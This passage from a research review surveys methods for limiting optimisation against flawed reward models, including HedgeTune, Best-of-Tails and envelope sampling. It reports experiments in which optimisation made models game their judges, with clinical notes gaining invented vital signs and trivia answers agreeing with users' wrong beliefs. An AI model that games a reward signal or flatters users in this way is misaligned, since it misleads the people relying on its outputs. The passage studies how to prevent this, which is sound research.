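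HedgeTune chooses the optimisation strength using a sample of outputs that have both a score and a true value. It replaces each score with its percentile u. The density ratio between best-of-n outputs and single draws depends only on u and n, so the method can use the same sample to predict the average true value for every n. It then solves for the n at which that average stops rising. If true value equals u up to 0.95 and then falls linearly to zero at u = 1, the predicted average peaks at 0.72 with six draws. With 50 draws it is 0.34, below the 0.48 for a single draw.

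For soft best-of-n, HedgeTune adjusts β instead of n. It stops strengthening the selection when score and true value are no longer positively correlated among the selected outputs. Khalaf and colleagues also propose choosing the number of outputs at random from a Poisson distribution, then keeping the output with the highest score. When scores are spread evenly, the KL divergence of this method is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the ideal penalised rule with the same average score.

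In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues had Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, write 60,000 responses to one prompt. They set each response's true value equal to its score from a reward model, except at the top of the ranking, where they made true value fall as the score rose. When only the top 5% were misscored, tuned soft best-of-n got about 10% more true value than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

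Khalaf and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, which followed the design of Gao and colleagues and used a large reward model as the standard of true value. They trained very small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 of the large model's comparisons, with 25% label noise in some runs. These small models scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When true value rose and then fell, all three rules could reach the peak with the right setting. When the small model was wrong throughout, the best setting was to sample from the reference without selection. The test shows how much a designer could gain by stopping at the right point, but not how few trusted scores are enough to find that point, because it used far more than most designers would have.

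### A different cap for each prompt

A single setting may be too strict for some prompts and too loose for others. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the setting for each prompt, based on how the highest scores among the sampled answers are spread.

Best-of-Tails chooses a point between the exponential weights of soft best-of-n and the more cautious, roughly linear weights of a χ² penalty. It is cautious when many answers score close to the maximum and more aggressive when very few do. (Hsu and colleagues call the crowded case "heavy-tailed", which differs from the meaning used so far.)

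The experiments compared Best-of-Tails with ordinary best-of-n, soft best-of-n and a fixed χ² rule on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and the mathematics and chemistry questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Three models with two to seven billion parameters wrote the answers, and four reward models with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters scored them. The true measure was whether the answer was correct. As the number of samples rose from 1 to 1,024, ordinary and soft best-of-n typically gained accuracy and then lost it, while the reward model's score kept rising. The fixed χ² rule avoided the fall but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached a higher peak than the fixed χ² rule and kept its gains. The results were similar on AlpacaFarm, a set of everyday instructions, with another reward model as the true measure.

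The method estimates the shape of the score distribution without trusted labels, though a designer still has to choose the strength of the penalty. The shape can't show whether the high-scoring answers are good. An easy question with hundreds of correct answers could produce the same distribution as a question on which the reward model overrates hundreds of wrong ones. Hsu and colleagues also warn that the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 samples and can be inaccurate when the scores have several peaks.

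### Correcting the score before optimising it

Dandapanthula and colleagues correct the judge before training and leave the cap unchanged, using the kind of targeted labelling described earlier. Their method, envelope sampling, starts from a model optimised against the uncorrected judge and gives more weight to that model's rarer outputs.

In one experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and a larger model judged how complete the notes were. The judge tended to overrate notes with invented vital signs. The researchers had another model rewrite the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes, then trained Qwen3-4B on the corrected judge's scores.

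| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| After training, judge corrected with ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| After training, judge corrected with envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

GPT-5.6 Terra, a stronger model, rated the quality of the notes in place of physicians. Both trained models used the same training method, including its pull towards the starting model, so that pull didn't prevent the damage in the middle row. The envelope samples did prevent it, but quality hardly rose above its starting level, though the notes became more complete according to the original judge.

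The other experiment used trivia questions for which the user had said they believed a wrong answer. The model could give either the correct answer or the user's, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Optimisation raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. With 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers, the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of those answers were correct and gave no information about the judge's flaw. With 256 envelope labels, the error rate fell to 2.1%.

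### What the caps have in common

Most of the caps that adapted to the quality of the score avoided the largest losses, but those that only changed the form of the penalty often did not. The χ² weights, for example, failed to do so on the drawer task. The automatic temperature also failed on that task with human labels. Even a well-chosen cap often did little more than preserve the reference's performance. On the robot arm, the cloned policy by itself beat every capped planner in the table, although Best-of-Tails and Carey's Hopper agent did improve on their references.

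These methods often need trusted data, though in different forms. Bakshi and Bose use 100 ranked pairs, HedgeTune needs true values for a sample of outputs, and Carey's quantilisers learned from hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. The quantiliser on the board of squares used only the displayed rewards, which worked because good squares outnumbered the faulty one.

When the score is good, whether a cap gives up gains depends on how the designer sets it. A worst-case rule gives up gains, as on the window task, and so does a fixed χ² penalty on many mathematics questions. HedgeTune estimates the whole curve of true value against search strength, so in principle it would choose the strongest search available if true value kept rising. The early quantiliser studies provide little evidence about this loss, since every task in them had a score that an optimiser could game.

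None of these experiments measured the average hidden harm k of ordinary options, stated the bound k/q in advance, and then checked it against the harm that followed. None ran a capped agent for a long time under a stated bound on its total harm, either. The quantiliser on the board ran for a million steps, but it made one important choice and then stayed where it was. The robot episodes lasted 150 or 200 steps. The calibrated rule's guarantee covers the choice among plans at each state, but the agent can still do worse by reaching worse states. The language-model tests dealt with single answers or notes. Answer keys or other models supplied the true measure, so no person judged whether the capped systems' outputs were better.
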